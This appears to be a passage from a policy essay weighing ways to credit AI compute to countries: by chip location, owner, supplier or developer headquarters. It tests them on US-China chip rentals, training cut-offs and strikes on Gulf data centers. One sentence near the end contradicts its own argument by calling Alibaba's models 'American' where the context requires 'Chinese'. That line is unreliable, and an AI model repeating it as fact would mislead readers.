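*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that some people call AI capability "sovereign" if it is located in the country, while others also require a local company or group to own it. Microsoft's chips in the UAE meet only the first definition, and G42's meet both. The chips that a Chinese developer rents in Malaysia are not sovereign Chinese capability under either definition.

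### When the developer copies the weights home

Assigning AI capability to the developer's home country works best after training, if the developer has kept the weights private. Once a model trained in Malaysia on US-designed chips has reached China, neither Malaysia nor the United States can take it back. Anyone who credited the model to either of them would be wrong about who can use it.

Malaysia could have stopped the training before it finished, as a defender of the location view can point out. That is a reason to say Malaysia has power over the next model, but not that it has this one.

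A better reply from supporters of the supplier view is that models age quickly, as DeepSeek's V3 did within two years. If the United States can keep a developer from training a replacement, the model the developer took home will soon matter less.

The view that AI capability belongs to the developer's home country is harder to defend when the developer publishes its models' weights. The Chinese developer Moonshot, which ran short of chips in 2026, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so an American cloud company can run them too, possibly on more chips than Moonshot has. China may therefore not be the country that can run the most copies of a model produced there. Moonshot does keep the knowledge that went into the model, which gives it an advantage in training the next one.

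### When someone ends access during training

Suppose a Chinese developer is halfway through a three-month training run on 15,000 B200s, the number Tencent reportedly rents in Japan, when it loses access to the chips. It may lose very little work. To resume a run exactly, a developer needs the weights and the training software's record of recent adjustments. For a model with a trillion weights, these might take up about 14 terabytes, seven times as much as the weights alone. A steady 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send them to China in about three hours, so the developer could save a copy there every day.

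The developer's main problem is where to finish the run. Heim estimates that replacing 100,000 B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. At that ratio, the developer would need about 45,000 Ascend chips. Training is already harder on Chinese chips, and switching to them mid-run would add work because engineers would have to adapt and retest the software.

An analyst who used only the headquarters view would have counted the 15,000 chips as Chinese capability until the day they disappeared. In defence of that view, the developer still has its engineers and money and could rent elsewhere, as Moonshot tried to do in Europe. This defence became much weaker in November 2026, because the developer's provider now needs an American licence for a large rental in any foreign country.

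The location view and the supplier view both fit this case better, since either the host country or the United States can end the run. The host can act faster, because the United States works through the company that owns the chips and gave owners 90 days to get a licence for existing rentals. If an owner ignored the deadline, its chips would keep running.

Supporters of the supplier view can reply that hardly any owner would give up all its future Nvidia chips to keep one tenant. Events in the first weeks of the November rule support their view, since some Nvidia sellers reportedly refused to supply any company that rented to Chinese customers.

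Malaysia and the United States can each block China's capability by stopping a training run, which gives them leverage in negotiations. But stopping the run does not give either country the capability to finish it. Malaysia would have idle chips and no model. The United States could train a similar model, but it could already do that.

### When a conflict cuts the link

Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf showed a weakness in the view that AI capability belongs to the country with the chips. After the strikes, Amazon's sites in other countries were more useful to its customers than any authority the UAE had over the damaged ones.

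In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had paused plans to lease a huge data center in the UAE after similar sites were damaged, according to ПРАЙМ's *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026). The pause may affect only later phases of Stargate UAE, because in November Epoch AI still listed OpenAI as the user of the first phase. The UAE reportedly plans to spread the later data centers around the country, which might save more of the chips in an attack but would not bring back a tenant that had decided to leave.

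The location view fits China much better. In a conflict with the United States, Chinese companies would probably lose all the chips they rent abroad, which provide 36% of their compute on Zakaria's middle figures. They could still run the models they had copied to China, including for the Chinese military, but would train new ones more slowly. Counting the rented chips as China's would therefore overstate its wartime compute.

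Supporters of the headquarters view can point out that Amazon's customers recovered because the company had data centers in many countries. This argument applies to American companies, which also have most of their chips at home, but not to a Chinese company whose foreign chips all depend on American suppliers.

The supplier view is weakest in a short war. By Zakaria's count, China made about half of its remaining compute itself, and the foreign chips in the country would still work when the war began. The supplier would matter more in a long war, since chips break and newer ones replace them. China could keep making its own chips, but far fewer than the United States and its allies.

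Defenders of the divided view can meet all three tests more easily, because they can name a different country for each. The view is less helpful to an official who needs a single answer, such as whether Nscale may keep renting chips to ByteDance. BIS has chosen to make that decision based on where the customer is headquartered.

### Does the capability belong to companies instead?

Companies, rather than countries, train models and sign leases. A critic of all four views could therefore argue that a country has its own AI capability only if its government can direct the companies that have it.

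Robert Reich, who later became US labor secretary, made a related argument in his debate with Tyson. He wrote in *The American Prospect* (1991) that the United States should pay less attention to the nationality of companies and more to whether its workers were gaining the skills they needed. President-elect Bill Clinton sided with Tyson in 1992, according to Bob Woodward's book *The Agenda*. Reich kept to his argument, later writing that American corporations "aren't set up to represent America's interests" (Reich, 2015).

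AI companies' commercial interests can conflict with their home government's policy. Oracle reportedly agreed to rent about 100,000 chips to Tencent while the US government was trying to slow Chinese AI. Nvidia's chief executive has pressed Washington to allow more sales to China. Both companies are in business to sell computing power, so neither was being unusually disloyal.

National totals also combine companies that compete with one another. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and many others each have only part of China's compute, spread across several kinds of chips and several countries. No Chinese developer could use it all for one training run. Likewise, no American developer could use the combined compute of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for one training run.

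A government can stop a company from doing something even if it can't order the company to do something else. BIS could stop Oracle from renting chips to Tencent by refusing it a licence, though refusing a licence would not make Oracle train a model for the Pentagon. The critic therefore goes too far in saying that a country has nothing until its government can give orders.

A country also gains from companies its government doesn't direct. They pay taxes, train engineers and sell AI services to other businesses, usually more at home than anywhere else. Tyson's figures are old and cover all kinds of industries, but they support this part of the argument.

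The objection matters most for military uses and in a crisis, when a government may need a particular model on particular chips immediately. It matters less for economic strength. A national total is best read as an upper limit on what a government could use. How much it could actually use depends on its laws and its relations with the companies.

### Which claims about national leads hold up?

The United States has far more AI compute than China, whether chips are counted by location, owner or designer. It is also ahead when they are counted by user, even in a comparison designed to favor China. The five leading American laboratories alone used at least 4.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on the low end of Epoch AI's range for each one. Zakaria's highest estimate for all Chinese users, including smuggled and rented chips, is 3.6 million.

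Another way to test the claim is to count every disputed chip as China's. American companies owned about 14.2 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count. If Chinese companies rented 1.8 million, Zakaria's highest figure, and all of these belonged to American companies, reassigning them would leave the United States with 12.4 million and China with 3.6 million. The United States would still have more than three times as many.

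The size of the lead is much less certain. Heim writes that the United States has roughly 10 times as much compute as China, but the chart in his article shows shares of 77% and 12%, a ratio of about 6 to 1. Epoch AI's later figures give 7 to 1 by location and 14 to 1 by owner, so a ratio is hard to interpret without knowing which chips it covers.

Spending figures can exaggerate America's lead. Brookings compares plans by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to spend $650 billion in one year with Alibaba's plan to spend over $53 billion in three. Together, the four American companies would spend about 37 times as much per year as Alibaba, but on average each would spend about nine times as much. The figures also assign spending to the country where a company is headquartered, so the American total includes data centers abroad and chips rented to Chinese companies.

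The American lead is much smaller when measured by the best models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap between American and Chinese frontier models has shrunk from an estimated 12 to 14 months to about two or three. The United States would keep a small lead even if models were counted by where the chips are instead of where the developer is headquartered, because Alibaba's models would then count as Malaysian rather than American.

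The Asia Society goes further and cites the small gap as evidence that the United States can't keep its lead by denying China compute. The gap can't show that, because until November 2026 Chinese companies could still rent the chips they could not buy. The gap also leaves out the stronger models that American laboratories keep for internal use, and it doesn't measure how many copies of its models each country can run.

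Claims that a host country has become an AI power need the most care, because they often rely on planned megawatts or investment. Johor's data centers show that Malaysia is a good place to build them, but not that it can train a leading model. The UAE has a better claim because it has its own developers and chips, but it still needs American permission to buy more of the best chips.
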